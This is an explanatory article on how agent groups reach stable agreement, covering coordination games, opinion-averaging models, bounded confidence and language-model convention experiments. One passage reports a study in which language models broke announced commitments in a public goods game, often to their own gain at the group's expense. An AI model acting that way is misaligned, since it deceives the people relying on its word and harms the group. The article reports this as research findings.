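# How groups of agents reach stable agreement, and whether smarter agents get there faster

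## Agreement, equilibrium and speed: what the words mean

A group is in consensus when all its members hold the same position or take the same action. For example, drivers in a country keep to the same side of the road, traders accept the same money, and birds in a flock turn together. Authorities impose some of these agreements, while others arise with nobody in charge, as members respond only to the few others they meet. Philosophers, economists, biologists and physicists have long studied how agreement arises this way, and computer scientists now study it in groups of AI agents. Much of the work concerns why agreements last and how long groups take to reach them. A newer question is whether groups with more capable members reach agreement faster.

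### A game with ten names

*Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2024) describes a small game that introduces most of the vocabulary. The players were groups of 24 language-model agents, programs in which a large language model reads a situation and chooses what to say or do. At each step, two randomly chosen agents each picked one of ten names (in practice, single letters) without seeing the other's pick. If the names matched, both agents gained 100 points. If not, both lost 50. Each agent could look back at only its last five encounters. The researchers did not tell the agents that they belonged to a group, and offered no reward for agreement across the whole group.

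Suppose that a share p of the group says M. An agent that says M then meets a match with probability p, and earns on average

100p − 50(1 − p) = 150p − 50.

When each of the ten names is used by a tenth of the group, the payoff for saying any of them is −35. The payoff for saying M rises to zero when a third of the group says it, and to 100 when everyone does. The same formula applies to every other name, so the most common name always has the highest payoff. In game theory, an agent's *best response* is the choice with the highest payoff given what the others are doing. In a *coordination game*, each agent does best by making the same choice as the others.

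If everyone says M, an agent that switches to Q on its own loses 50 points in every encounter instead of gaining 100, so it is 150 points worse off each time. "All say M" is therefore an equilibrium. So are the nine other states in which everyone says the same name, and the payoffs don't favor any one of the ten.

Each of these ten states is a *convention*, a shared way of acting that each member follows because the others do, though another way would have served as well. The idea owes most to the philosopher David Lewis, and *Convention for One* (2026) describes his 1969 account as arguably still the received view in philosophy. Lewis's definition, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007) reproduces it, has five clauses. Everyone conforms to the regularity; everyone expects the others to conform; everyone has roughly the same preferences over the possible outcomes;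 everyone wants full conformity provided that all but one conform; and everyone would want the same of some rival regularity if that were in force. The last clause captures what is arbitrary about conventions, and it excludes eating and sleeping because no rival practice could replace them.

Lewis also required these clauses to be common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows they hold, everyone knows that everyone knows this, and so on without end. The agents in the matching game cannot meet this requirement because they do not know that there is a group. Several philosophers have criticized the requirement, and most research on how conventions form does not assume it.

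### Holding, stopping and returning

The word "equilibrium" has more than one meaning in this literature, and the meanings can come apart.

In game theory, "equilibrium" usually means a *Nash equilibrium*, named after the mathematician John Nash, which is a state in which no agent gains by changing its choice alone. The equilibrium is strict if any agent who changed alone would lose, as when everyone says M.

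Many models of opinion have no payoffs. In the simplest, agents copy one another, and "equilibrium" means a state that the process no longer leaves. Consensus is such a state, because agents who all hold the same opinion have nothing different to copy. Baronchelli (2017), in *The Emergence of Consensus*, a short review of the field, notes that most models treat consensus as permanent once reached, although real social agreements are often fragile.

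An equilibrium is *stable* if the group returns to it after a small disturbance. A Nash equilibrium can be unstable. Suppose every agent in the matching game picks its name at random, with equal chances for all ten. Every name earns −35, so no agent gains by changing, and the state is a Nash equilibrium. But chance will soon put M at, say, 11 per cent of the group. M then earns −33.5, while the other names earn slightly less than −35 on average. Agents that follow the payoffs move towards M, which widens the gap, so the group would not stay in the random state for long.

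By contrast, if all agents say M and some switch to Q, M still gives a higher payoff as long as it remains the more common name, so agents that choose best responses switch back. A state's *basin of attraction* is the set of starting points from which a group ends up in that state.

The calculation assumes that agents follow the payoffs. Ashery and colleagues ran groups of Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct agents, each starting with a memory of only successful encounters using the name Q. The groups switched to M at once without outside influence, although staying with Q had the same payoff. The payoffs alone therefore cannot establish that an agreement is stable, because stability also depends on the agents.

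Researchers also measure how firmly a convention holds by adding a *committed minority*, members who always push one option. The *critical mass* is the smallest share of such members that can overturn an established convention. Agents that responded perfectly to the makeup of the whole group would switch only once half of it was committed. Agents that learn from a few recent encounters can need far fewer committed members. Baronchelli reports a critical mass of about 10 per cent in one much-studied model, and in the language-model groups it ranged from 2 to 67 per cent, depending on the language model and the name being replaced. For most of the language models, Ashery and colleagues counted a convention as overturned only if the group switched within 30 rounds, so a smaller minority might have succeeded given more time.

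### An agreement that does not hold by itself

People often use "agreement" for something else, an exchange of promises. The standard example of a promise that fails to hold is the *prisoner's dilemma*, a game that goes back to an experiment by Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher at the RAND Corporation in 1950. Two players each choose to cooperate or to defect. With commonly used payoffs, one player's points are:

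| | The other cooperates | The other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 3 | 0 |
| Defect | 5 | 1 |

Suppose both players promise to cooperate, then choose once, in private, and never meet again. If the other player keeps the promise, a player gets 5 by breaking it and 3 by keeping it. If the other breaks it, a player gets 1 by breaking it too and 0 by keeping it. Each player therefore does better by defecting, whatever the other does. Mutual defection is the game's only equilibrium, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) explains, though both players would get 3 instead of 1 if they both cooperated. In the matching game, a promise to say M needs no enforcement, because a player who expects the other to keep it wants to keep it too.

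A promise to cooperate that is worthless in a single round can describe an equilibrium when the game is repeated. In comments on Flood and Dresher's draft, Nash described a strategy of cooperating until the other player defects, then defecting forever. Suppose that after each round the game continues with probability d. If both players follow this strategy, each expects 3/(1 − d) points. A player who breaks the promise now gets 5 points at once and 1 in every later round, for an expected total of 5 + d/(1 − d). Keeping the promise is at least as good when d is one half or more.

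*Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives partial evidence of how language models treat unenforced promises. It tested nine models in six one-shot games. None was the prisoner's dilemma, but one was a public goods game with the same temptation, because players pay into a pool that benefits everyone and each does better by holding back. The models departed from publicly announced actions in 56.6 per cent of scenarios, though many of these departures did the group no harm. Where breaking the promise would benefit the agent and harm the group, the models broke it in 38.4 per cent of cases. The researchers wrote the announcements, so the experiment did not test whether models keep promises they make themselves.

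### Counting the time

Measuring how fast a group agrees requires a definition of agreement. Strict consensus is easy to recognise, but large groups rarely reach it. Starnini, Baumann and colleagues (2026) point out in *Opinion dynamics* that measures of approximate consensus can rank the same groups differently. For example, a vote with 85 per cent against and 15 per cent in favour has a larger biggest camp than one with 80 per cent neutral and the rest split evenly, but the second has a smaller spread of opinion. In the matching game, names have no natural order, so the only sensible measures are the size of the largest camp and the rate at which encounters succeed. To decide whether a group had gone over to a new name, Ashery and colleagues required success in 95 per cent of the latest 3N encounters, where N is the size of the group. For 24 agents, that means at least 69 of the last 72.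 Agreement can also be local, with each neighbourhood settled on its own name while the population as a whole remains divided.

*Convergence time* is how long a group takes to reach consensus. Theorists usually mean an average over many runs, whichever option wins; *Generalized voter-like models on heterogeneous networks* (2012) defines it this way. An average over only the runs that ended in agreement leaves out the groups that never agreed, so it means little without the share of runs that reached consensus.

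The unit used to measure speed matters as much. A study may count rounds, in which every agent has a turn; interactions between two agents; messages sent; or updates per agent, the number of times each agent reconsiders its choice. Imagine three groups. In two, members meet in pairs and each sends the other one message per meeting. In the third, every member writes to every other member in every round.

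| Group | Rounds | Messages in all | Updates per agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 agents, in pairs | 15 | 360 | 15 |
| 24 agents, everyone to everyone | 3 | 1,656 | 3 |
| 200 agents, in pairs | 15 | 3,000 | 15 |

The group that writes to everyone is five times as fast as the small group of pairs measured in rounds, but more than four times as slow measured in messages. The two groups of pairs tie on rounds, but the larger one sends over eight times as many messages. Ashery and colleagues found a similar tie in practice, with groups of up to 200 agents agreeing in about as many rounds as small ones.

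Theory has the same ambiguity. In the *naming game*, a model in which agents invent words for an object, pass them on and eventually discard all but one, simulations had suggested that the time to consensus grows with the square root of the number of agents if each agent speaks at a constant rate. Foxall (2017), in *The Naming Game on the complete graph*, proved that it grows at least about that fast. If it grows with the square root, a group a hundred times larger needs ten times as many turns from each member and a thousand times as many in total, so it takes ten times as long if its members can talk at the same time and a thousand times as long if only one can talk at once.

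Clock time is a further matter. An agent that thinks for longer before each choice might save rounds and still finish later.

### What counts as ability

Studies that ask whether intelligence helps a group agree do not all measure the same thing. Five measures recur:

- a test score, for people who have taken a test of reasoning or general intelligence;
- memory length, the number of past encounters an agent takes into account, which was five in the matching game;
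- depth of reasoning, the number of steps an agent can follow in a chain such as "she expects me to expect her to say M";
- response precision, written β, a number for how reliably an agent follows the better-paying or more common option;
- a benchmark result, a language model's score on a standard set of tasks.

Response precision is a parameter, β, in mathematical models of choice. In a common version, an agent choosing between M and Q says M with probability 1/(1 + e^(−βD)), where D is the number of points by which M pays more. If 60 per cent of the group say M and the rest say Q, an agent earns 40 points for saying M and 10 for saying Q, so D is 30. With β at zero the agent picks at random. With β at 0.01 it says M 57 per cent of the time, and with β at 0.1, 95 per cent. The size of β is meaningful only relative to the units of the payoffs.

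There is no reason to expect the five to have the same effect. Suppose an agent uses whichever name it has met most often within its memory, and the group switches to a new name. An agent that remembers five encounters switches after meeting the new name three times, while one that remembers 25 needs thirteen meetings. The longer memory gives a better estimate of which name is common but makes the agent slower to change.

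Deeper reasoning doesn't help two agents who meet for the first time in the matching game if nothing sets one name apart. Even perfect reasoners can only guess, and they match one time in ten. A hint that both share helps. The economist Thomas Schelling asked people where and when they would meet a friend in New York if the two could not confer, and most chose Grand Central Station at noon. Agents may also have a *shared prior*, a leaning that all of them have before they interact, for example because they are copies of one model. When Ashery and colleagues let agents choose from the whole alphabet, individual agents overwhelmingly began with A, and their groups settled on A. Such a group can agree quickly because of its shared prior rather than its intelligence.

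### Whether, how fast and on what

Whether smarter agents agree sooner involves three separate questions: whether a group agrees, how fast it agrees, and what it agrees on. Doing better on one need not mean doing better on the others. In the matching game, it makes no difference which name the group agrees on, because all ten are equally good. The choice matters in the *stag hunt*, another coordination game, where a hunter who goes after hare gets 1 whatever the others do, while one who goes after stag gets 2 if the partner does the same and 0 otherwise. If a share p of the group hunts stag, the average payoff from hunting stag is 2p, so hare is the better choice whenever p is below one half. A group that starts with 40 per cent stag hunters and responds well to payoffs will settle on hare. Sharper responses get it there sooner, and the agreement is stable, but each hunter gets half of what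 they would if everyone hunted stag.

Each kind of evidence on these questions has limits. With a mathematical model, researchers can work out exactly what follows from a rule of behaviour, for groups of any size, but not whether real agents obey the rule. In experiments with people, researchers can observe real behaviour while controlling the payoffs and who meets whom, but the groups are small. Centola and Baronchelli's *The Spontaneous Emergence of Conventions* (2015), a well-known test of the naming game, used groups of at most 96 people. Studies of animals cover groups that must decide together to survive and cannot argue in words, but biologists can seldom vary an individual animal's ability.

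Experiments with language models are the most direct way to vary ability, because researchers can rerun a group dozens of times from the same start and swap one model for another. But a newer model differs from an older one in many respects at once, and copies of a single model are not independent of one another. Outside the laboratory, researchers can observe very large groups with real stakes, such as the Twitter users who settled on "RT" and "via" to mark a repeated message. The best-connected early users had an outsized influence on that result, and researchers cannot rerun the history with smarter users to see whether they would have settled sooner.

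## Theory: agents who average each other's opinions

One of the oldest models of agreement has no payoffs in it. Each agent holds an opinion in the form of a number, such as a forecast, a tax rate or the probability of a flood, and in every round it moves to an average of the opinions it hears. Opinions in the form of an essay or an argument have remained largely outside models of this kind, as Starnini and colleagues point out. The social psychologist John French proposed the rule in 1956 as a way to measure the power that members of a group have over one another. In 1974 the statistician Morris DeGroot put forward a more general version for experts who want to merge their probability estimates into one. The rule now goes by the name of the French–DeGroot model, and it fits on one line:

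x(t+1) = W x(t).

Here x(t) is the list of all the agents' opinions after t rounds, and W is a table of weights with a row and a column for each agent. The entry in row i and column j is the weight that agent i gives to agent j's opinion, or to its own opinion when i and j are the same. No weight is negative, and each row adds up to 1. Agent i's next opinion is the average of all the current opinions, weighted by the entries in row i. All agents revise their opinions at the same time, and the weights stay the same from round to round.

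Suppose three agents start at 0, 30 and 90, and each gives weight 1/2 to itself and 1/4 to each of the others. The agent at 0 moves to 1/2 × 0 + 1/4 × 30 + 1/4 × 90 = 30. The same calculation moves the agent at 30 to 37.5 and the agent at 90 to 52.5. The mean stays at 40. The agents began 40 below it, 10 below it and 50 above it, and after one round they are 10 below, 2.5 below and 12.5 above. Every round reduces each agent's distance from the mean to a quarter of what it was.

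### Why opinions meet, and where

An average never lies outside the range of the numbers that go into it, so the lowest opinion in the group can never fall and the highest can never rise. The group may still not agree, because two sets of agents that never hear each other can each settle on a different opinion. But if the opinion of some agent, A, reaches all the others, directly or through a chain of listeners, then after enough rounds every agent's opinion contains some minimum share of A's original opinion, say 5 per cent. Because all the opinions have that 5 per cent in common, the gap between the highest and lowest is at most 95 per cent of what it was. The gap shrinks by at least the same proportion over each further stretch of rounds, so it approaches zero.

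Proskurnikov and Tempo (2017), in *A Tutorial on Modeling and Analysis of Dynamic Social Networks. Part I*, state that when every agent gives some weight to its own opinion, the group reaches consensus from every starting point if and only if an agent like A exists. The weight on one's own opinion matters because two agents who each fully adopt the other's opinion will swap positions forever.

The group settles on a weighted average of the starting opinions. The weight on an agent's starting opinion is its influence, which French called social power. An agent's influence is the sum, over everyone who hears it (itself included), of the listener's influence times the weight the listener gives it. Proskurnikov and Tempo work this out for three agents in a line. The middle agent hears both ends, each end hears only the middle, and every agent gives equal weight to its own opinion and each opinion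 it hears. The middle agent has 3/7 of the influence and each end has 2/7. If the agents start at 0, 30 and 90, in that order, they agree on 38.6, while the unweighted average is 40.

Agreement reached by averaging is only partly stable. Suppose three agents with equal influence agree on 40, and one is then pushed to 43. Averaging brings the group back together, but at 41 instead of 40, so a series of small pushes can move the group to any opinion. In the matching game, by contrast, agents that choose best responses return to the old name after a small disturbance.

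### The half-life of disagreement

The speed depends only on W. Some patterns of opinion keep their shape under averaging and are multiplied by the same factor every round, called an *eigenvalue* of W. When everyone agrees, nothing changes, so one eigenvalue is 1. The others belong to patterns of disagreement, and the largest of them in absolute size is the *second eigenvalue*, λ2. Its pattern fades most slowly, so after a few rounds nearly all the remaining disagreement has that pattern. In the example of three agents who started at 0, 30 and 90, every disagreement shrinks to a quarter of its size each round, so λ2 is 1/4.

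After t rounds, a fraction |λ2|^t of the slowest disagreement remains. Setting that fraction to one half gives

half-life = ln 2 / (−ln |λ2|).

For λ2 = 1/4, the half-life is half a round. Now consider twenty agents in a circle, each giving weight 1/2 to itself and 1/4 to each of its two neighbours. The slowest pattern to fade is a single wave, with high opinions on one side of the circle and low ones on the other. An agent at the top of the wave has neighbours with almost the same opinion, so averaging barely moves it. Here λ2 is 1/2 + 1/2 cos(360°/20), or 0.976, and the half-life is about 28 rounds. If each agent instead keeps weight 1/2 on itself and divides the rest equally among the other nineteen, λ2 is 1/2 − 1/38, or 0.474, and the half-life is about one round.

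| Group | λ2 | Half-life in rounds | Messages per half-life |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 agents in a ring | 0.976 | 28 | about 1,100 |
| 20 agents, everyone hears everyone | 0.474 | 0.9 | about 350 |
| 40 agents in a ring | 0.994 | 112 | about 9,000 |
| 40 agents, everyone hears everyone | 0.487 | 1.0 | about 1,500 |

Doubling the size of a ring quadruples the number of rounds it needs to reach agreement, while a group in which everyone hears everyone agrees in one round at any size. That group sends far more messages per round, but fewer in total. Researchers have since tested such predictions on networks of language models.

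The formula does not include the agents' opinions, which limits how much abler agents can speed up agreement. Suppose ability means a better first guess. Agents whose first guesses are all close to the truth are also close to one another, so they start with less disagreement, but it shrinks at the same rate. If their opinions start half as far apart, they reach agreement one half-life sooner, which is about 28 rounds in the ring of twenty and about one round where everyone hears everyone.

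### Camps that listen mostly to themselves

Many real groups consist of clusters of similar people, and few look like a ring. Sociologists call the habit of associating with people like oneself *homophily*. Golub and Jackson (2008), in *How Homophily Affects Learning and Diffusion in Networks*, worked out how it affects averaging. Suppose a typical agent has nine friends in its own camp and one in the other, and weighs all ten equally. If one camp starts at 0 and the other at 100, one round takes them to about 10 and 90. The gap shrinks to 80 per cent of its original size, so λ2 is 0.8 and the half-life is about three rounds. If only one friend in a hundred is from the other camp, the half-life is about 34 rounds.

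Doubling everyone's friends, to eighteen inside and two outside, doesn't change how fast the agents agree, because a tenth of the influence on each agent still comes from outside. Golub and Jackson prove that in large random networks the number of links stops mattering once it passes a low threshold. Extra links helped the ring of twenty because they ran to distant parts of the circle and changed whom each agent listened to. With m camps of equal size and a share h of each agent's links inside its own camp, λ2 is close to (mh − 1)/(m − 1). With h at nine-tenths, ten camps therefore need almost six rounds to halve their disagreement, compared with three for two camps.

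By contrast, news that people pass on to everyone they know spreads faster when there are more links, and homophily doesn't change the average time it takes, provided the camps keep some minimum of contact. Golub and Jackson apply this to social networking software that makes it easier to find similar people. Users would have more links, and a larger share of them would be inside their own camp, so news would travel faster but opinions would converge more slowly.

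They tested the theory by simulating opinions and averaging on the real friendship networks of 84 schools, and the time to consensus varied with homophily as predicted. This shows that real networks have the structure the theory needs, but it doesn't test whether teenagers average their friends' opinions.

### Agents who hold on to their opinions

Averaging leads to agreement so readily that in the 1960s the psychologist Robert Abelson wondered "what on earth one must assume" to get a community that stays divided. One answer is that some agents are stubborn. In the French–DeGroot model, an agent that gives all its weight to its own opinion never changes it. If there is one such agent and its opinion reaches everyone, the whole group ends up agreeing with it. If there are two with different opinions, consensus is impossible, and the others settle somewhere in between.

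The sociologist Noah Friedkin and the mathematician Eugene Johnsen added degrees of stubbornness in the 1990s. In their model, an agent's next opinion is

(1 − θ) × (the weighted average it would have moved to) + θ × (its own starting opinion),

where θ runs from 0, for an agent with no attachment to where it began, to 1, for one that never moves. Researchers still use the rule in this form, for instance in *Intransigence or compromise* (2026). According to Proskurnikov and Tempo, experiments with small and medium-sized groups have supported it, which is more than most models of opinion can claim.

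A little stubbornness is enough to prevent consensus. If the three agents who start at 0, 30 and 90 each have a θ of 0.1, they settle at about 35, 39 and 46, and 13 per cent of their original disagreement remains. They also settle slightly faster than before, because each round reduces their distance from the resting point to 22.5 per cent of its previous value instead of 25. With θ at 0.5, each round reduces it to 12.5 per cent, but well over half of the original disagreement remains. Ranking groups only by how quickly their opinions stop moving would therefore put the stubborn ones first.

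### Agents who ignore distant opinions

Another possible answer to Abelson's question, which needs no stubborn agents, is that people listen only to those whose opinions are already fairly close to their own. In models of *bounded confidence*, each agent has a range, ε, and ignores every opinion further than that from its own. Lorenz (2006), in *Fostering Consensus in Multidimensional Continuous Opinion Dynamics under Bounded Confidence*, compares the two best-known versions. In Rainer Hegselmann and Ulrich Krause's version, all agents move at once, each to the average of the opinions within its range, as in a meeting. In the version by Guillaume Deffuant, Gérard Weisbuch and their colleagues, two random agents meet at a time, and both move to the midpoint of their opinions if they are within range of each other.

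Under the Hegselmann–Krause rule, three agents at 0, 30 and 90 with a range of 40 split permanently in the first round. The two lower agents move to 15, while the third hears neither of them and stays at 90. With a range of 60, the agent at 30 hears both of the others, which keeps the group connected. The opinions become 15, 40 and 60, so everyone is now in range of everyone else, and in the next round all three move to 38.3. The weights depend on the opinions, so there is no single λ2 and no fixed half-life.

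Larger groups split for a similar reason. Agents with the most extreme opinions have neighbours on one side only, so they move inwards, and crowds form near the ends of the scale and draw in agents from the middle. If the middle empties before the crowds are in range of each other, the group stays split. When opinions start evenly spread from 0 to 1 and everyone can hear everyone, the Hegselmann–Krause rule needs a range of about 0.2 for consensus. In Lorenz's simulations of 200 agents, groups that met in pairs needed a range about a quarter wider than groups that met all together.

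Convergence is slowest near the borderline between unity and division. Near a range of 0.2, Lorenz describes two large clusters with a few agents between them who interact with both and pull them together very gradually. Halfway through, an observer would mistake the group for a divided one.

*On Opinion Dynamics in Heterogeneous Networks* (Mirtabatabaei and Bullo, 2010) studies agents with different ranges. It shows that once the pattern of who hears whom stops changing, even an agent that adjusts quickly settles only as fast as the slowest group it listens to, directly or through others. *A Tutorial on Modeling and Analysis of Dynamic Social Networks. Part II* (2018) describes simulations in which some ranges allowed consensus with a few stubborn agents present but not with many.

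### Agents who copy the winners

In all these models, agents differ in whom they listen to and how far they shift their opinions, but none is smarter than another. Zhu, Jiang and Li (2021) introduce "smart" agents in *The critical behavior of Hegselmann-Krause opinion model with smart agents*. Their agents hold opinions between −1 and 1 and take part in a gambling game. Agents with positive opinions share one pot of money and agents with negative opinions share another, and those with more extreme opinions draw more from their pot. Anyone who draws at least the average across all agents gains 5 points, and everyone else loses 5.

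Ordinary agents average the opinions of all the friends within their range. A smart agent adopts the average opinion of only those friends within range who have the most points so far, or keeps its own opinion if nobody has more points than it does. In most of the simulations, all the money was in the negative pot, so only agents with opinions of −0.25 or lower won points at the start.

The researchers compared speeds with a range wide enough to cover every opinion, which turns the ordinary agents into plain averagers. On regular networks, where each agent is linked to its nearest neighbours, the smart groups were much faster. Their time to consensus grew as the number of agents to the power 0.7, against 1.7 for ordinary agents, so a network ten times larger took smart agents about five times as long and ordinary agents about fifty times as long. The smart agents were probably faster because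 a copied opinion passes along the network unchanged, whereas averaging dilutes an opinion at every step, which is also why the ring is slow.

On *scale-free* networks, in which a few hubs have very many links, the result reversed. Ordinary agents took about the same time to agree at any group size, presumably because the hubs mix opinions quickly. The smart agents' time rose with the logarithm of the group's size, and Zhu and colleagues conclude that smart agents take longer on such networks.

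Smart agents also had to listen to a wider range of opinions to reach agreement at all. In a fully connected group, ordinary agents on this scale need a range of 0.4. Smart agents need 1.25, because an agent at 1 has to be able to hear a winner and the nearest winners are at −0.25. On sparse networks the thresholds are 1 for ordinary agents and 2 for smart agents, so smart agents reach consensus only if they are willing to listen to anyone. In a fully connected group, ordinary agents meet near 0, the middle of the scale, while smart agents end up near −1, the extreme of the side with the money.

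With the range still covering every opinion, sparse networks reached full consensus only if all the agents were smart or all were ordinary. They were most fragmented when about 70 per cent were ordinary. A smart agent that has more points than its friends does not move, and ordinary agents between several such neighbours settle on compromises that no smart agent will copy. The clearest case is a star, in which the other agents are linked only to a central one. The group agrees if the central agent is smart, but if it is ordinary, the smart agents around it keep their own opinions. When every agent could hear all the others, nearly all mixtures reached consensus.

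The smart groups' speed also depends on the game being lopsided, because copying successful agents unites a group when the winners are on the same side. If the smaller pot holds more than a third as much as the larger one, winners appear on both sides at the start, and a group of only smart agents fails to agree even when every agent hears all the others. Below a third, consensus appeared only for some divisions of the money.

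### Leaders who talk more

Perret and Powers, in *An investigation of the role of leadership in consensus decision-making*, varied the agents' personalities instead. In each step of their simulations, one agent speaks and another listens and shifts towards the speaker's opinion. Agents differ in persuasiveness (how far they shift a listener's opinion), stubbornness (how little their own opinion shifts) and talkativeness (how often they speak). Most groups had 100 members, including some leaders, who scored higher on all three traits. A group counted as having reached agreement when the standard deviation of its opinions, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell below 0.05.

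Without leaders, agreement took about 2,000 conversations. One very influential leader made it far quicker than any other arrangement. With the researchers' settings, a leader ten times as talkative as a follower does 99 per cent of the talking, and one ten times as persuasive wins over a follower completely in a single conversation. Adding more such leaders slows agreement, because followers go back and forth between them. In the researchers' approximation for leaders who do nearly all the talking, agreement takes about 1,000 conversations with two leaders and about 1,800 with ten. When the leaders' opinions started as far apart as possible, groups with several leaders were slower on average than groups with none. Several weak leaders brought agreement faster than one weak leader, since they soon convinced each other and then acted as one.

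The leader's talkativeness had the largest effect on how quickly the group agreed. A leader who was persuasive but spoke no more than anyone else did not speed the group up, and stubbornness on its own made little difference. The faster groups ended up with a decision close to the leader's first opinion and far from what most members had wanted. Whether that is a loss depends on how good the leader's opinion was, which the model does not represent because Perret and Powers deliberately left out knowledge and treated every decision as equally good.

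### Whether any of this is intelligence

Persuasiveness, stubbornness, talkativeness and range are traits of temperament or position. A person could be high or low on any of them at any level of intelligence, and none corresponds to a test score, memory length or depth of reasoning. Copying the winners comes closest to ability as other studies measure it, because an agent with high response precision also favors higher payoffs. But Zhu and colleagues' smart agents imitate whoever has the most points without working out which opinion earns the most, which would serve them badly if points came from luck.

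Ability could still affect an averaging model through the weights, where it can either slow agreement or speed it up. Agents who know a lot have reason to give their own opinions more weight. If the three agents at 0, 30 and 90 each give themselves weight 0.9 instead of 0.5, the half-life of their disagreement rises from half a round to more than four rounds. But if one agent knows more and the others recognise it, they can give it nine-tenths of their weight, and their distance from its opinion then shrinks by nine-tenths each round. Whether expertise speeds up agreement therefore depends more on whether the others recognise it than on how much the expert knows.

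Averaging can be the correct response to a first round of independent estimates, as Golub and Jackson note, but a highly capable agent would not keep averaging in the same way. From the second round on, a neighbour's opinion already contains other people's estimates, including the agent's own, and an agent that keeps averaging counts them again. To do better, an agent has to keep track of where each piece of information came from. In the ring of twenty, an estimate takes ten rounds to reach the far side. Agents who passed on every starting estimate they had collected, with its owner's name, would therefore all know all twenty after ten rounds, and if they combined them by the same rule they would agree exactly. Averaging agents would need about 186 rounds to remove 99 per cent of their disagreement. Where everyone hears everyone, passing on the estimates takes one round and averaging takes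 about six, so better reasoning saves much less time.

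## Theory: agents who do what pays given what others do

Agents in a coordination game lose something if they fail to agree, unlike agents who average, who converge because of the rule they follow. That loss holds a convention in place. Lewis and Schelling started from what people expect of one another, either because of an established practice or because one option stands out. In the early 1990s Peyton Young and other economists showed that conventions can form without common knowledge or a shared hint. Their agents look at what others have been doing, choose the best response to it, and occasionally make a mistake. The rate of mistakes affects whether a convention forms, how soon, and how long it lasts.

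### How precise the agents have to be

In a two-name version of the matching game, agents say M or Q, and again gain 100 points for a match and lose 50 for a mismatch. M's margin, m, is the share of the group saying M minus the share saying Q, so a 60–40 split in M's favor gives m = 0.2. An agent that says M matches with probability (1 + m)/2 and earns 25 + 75m points on average. An agent that says Q earns 25 − 75m on average, which is 150m points less.

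The formula for response precision turns this difference into a *noisy best response*, in which an agent says M with probability

P = 1/(1 + e^(−150m/τ)),

where τ is the noise, measured in points. The same expression can take the form

P = ½[1 + tanh(βm)], with β = 75/τ.

The function tanh is an S-shaped curve that runs from −1 to 1. Here β is response precision relative to the stakes of the game, so it is 75 times the per-point figure used earlier. An agent with a precision of 0.01 per point has a β of 0.75, and one with 0.1 per point has a β of 7.5. Auletta, Ferraioli and colleagues (2011), in *Metastability of Logit Dynamics for Coordination Games*, treat β as the players' level of rationality, from none at zero to full rationality at infinity.

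Suppose that agents reconsider one at a time, in random order, and that a round is as many turns as there are agents. An agent that has just had its turn says M with probability P and Q with probability 1 − P, so on average it adds P − (1 − P) = tanh(βm) to the margin. The margin therefore drifts from m towards tanh(βm), and it comes to rest only where

m = tanh(βm).

An even split, m = 0, always satisfies this equation, but the group stays there only if small leads shrink. When m is small, tanh(βm) is close to βm. With β at 0.8, a lead of 10 points therefore produces choices with a lead of about 8 points, and the lead keeps shrinking toward zero. With β at 1.5, the same lead produces choices with a lead of about 15 points, and it grows. No majority lasts when β is below 1. When β is exactly 1, an agent facing a unanimous group still departs from it 12 per cent of the time.

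Above the threshold, the lead grows until mistakes balance the pull of the majority. The lead settles near 0.86 at β = 1.5, a split of 93 to 7, and near 0.96 at β = 2, a split of 98 to 2. Physicists use the same equation for a magnet, which loses its magnetism above a critical temperature. De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia (2025), in *AI Agents Can Coordinate Beyond Human Scale*, found that the equation also describes most of the language models they tested, with a β that tends to fall as groups grow.

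### From a large majority to everyone

Full agreement takes a higher precision β than a lasting majority does, because it requires a moment when nobody is in error. When everyone says M, an agent whose turn comes says Q with probability of about e^(−2β), so a group of N agents has roughly N × e^(−2β) dissenters at any time. De Marzo and colleagues place the border between quick agreement and practically none at β = (ln N)/2, where that number is one. The border is at about β = 2 for 50 agents and 3.5 for 1,000.

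Above the border, the time to full agreement grows with the logarithm of N, for two reasons. First, a group that starts evenly split gets its first lead by chance, typically of about √N agents, or a margin of 1/√N. While the lead is small, it multiplies by e^(β−1) every round, so it takes about ln N/(2(β − 1)) rounds to become large. Second, the holdouts have to switch, and even a perfectly precise agent cannot switch before its turn. With random turns, the number still waiting falls by a factor of e each round, so half the group takes about ln N rounds to shrink to a single agent. Making the group a hundred times larger adds only about five rounds to this second stage.

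Below the border there is a steady supply of dissenters, and unanimity has to wait until all of them happen to be absent at once. Each additional agent lowers the chance of that by a constant factor, so the wait grows exponentially with N. At β = 2 the figures are roughly these:

| Agents | Dissenters at a typical moment | Rounds until everyone agrees |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1 | around 10 |
| 500 | 11 | over 2,000 |
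| 1,000 | 21 | about 20 million |

In practice, the group of 1,000 never reaches strict consensus, which would take 20 million rounds, although 98 per cent of its members say the same name at any moment. It would reach approximate consensus within a few rounds by the test that Ashery and colleagues used, success in 95 per cent of recent encounters, because two random members match 96 per cent of the time.

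### Leaving a convention

The two names in the matching game are equally good. Suppose instead that agents get 2 points each for matching on A, 1 each for matching on B, and nothing for a mismatch. Ten agents all use B, and in every round each plays once with each of the other nine. They would all do better on A, but an agent that switches alone gets 0 points a round instead of 9. If k of the others use A, an agent gets 2k points by using A and 9 − k by using B, so A is better when k is above 3. Four of the ten have to switch together before the rest have a reason to follow.

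In *Learning, Mutation, and Long Run Equilibria in Games* (Kandori, Mailath and Rob, 1993), random mistakes, called mutations, push the group from one stable agreement to another. Suppose each agent chooses the better option given the previous round, but slips to the other option 5 per cent of the time. In a group of ten, at least four agents must slip together to move the group, which happens about once in 970 rounds. In a group of 100, at least 34 must slip together, which happens about once in 10^19 rounds.

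Going back from A to B is harder still, because seven of the ten agents have to make a mistake in the same round, which happens about once in 12 million rounds. In the long run, the group therefore spends more than 99.9 per cent of its time on A, and that share rises as mistakes become rarer. Mailath and colleagues call a state that survives in this way a *long-run equilibrium*. Young's term, *stochastically stable*, is now more common.

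The convention that survives need not be the one with the highest payoff. In the stag hunt, suppose a hare is worth 1.5 instead of 1, and a stag is worth 2 if the partner hunts it too. A hunter then prefers stag only if more than three-quarters of the others hunt it. The group abandons stag if slightly more than a quarter of hunters switch to hare by mistake, but returns to stag only if more than three-quarters switch back by mistake. Mistakes therefore favour hare, although every hunter would earn more if they all hunted stag. Economists call hare *risk-dominant* here because it is the better choice for someone who thinks the others are equally likely to do either. The argument assumes that mistakes are equally common under both conventions. If agents made fewer mistakes under one, it could outlast a rival that would otherwise have won.

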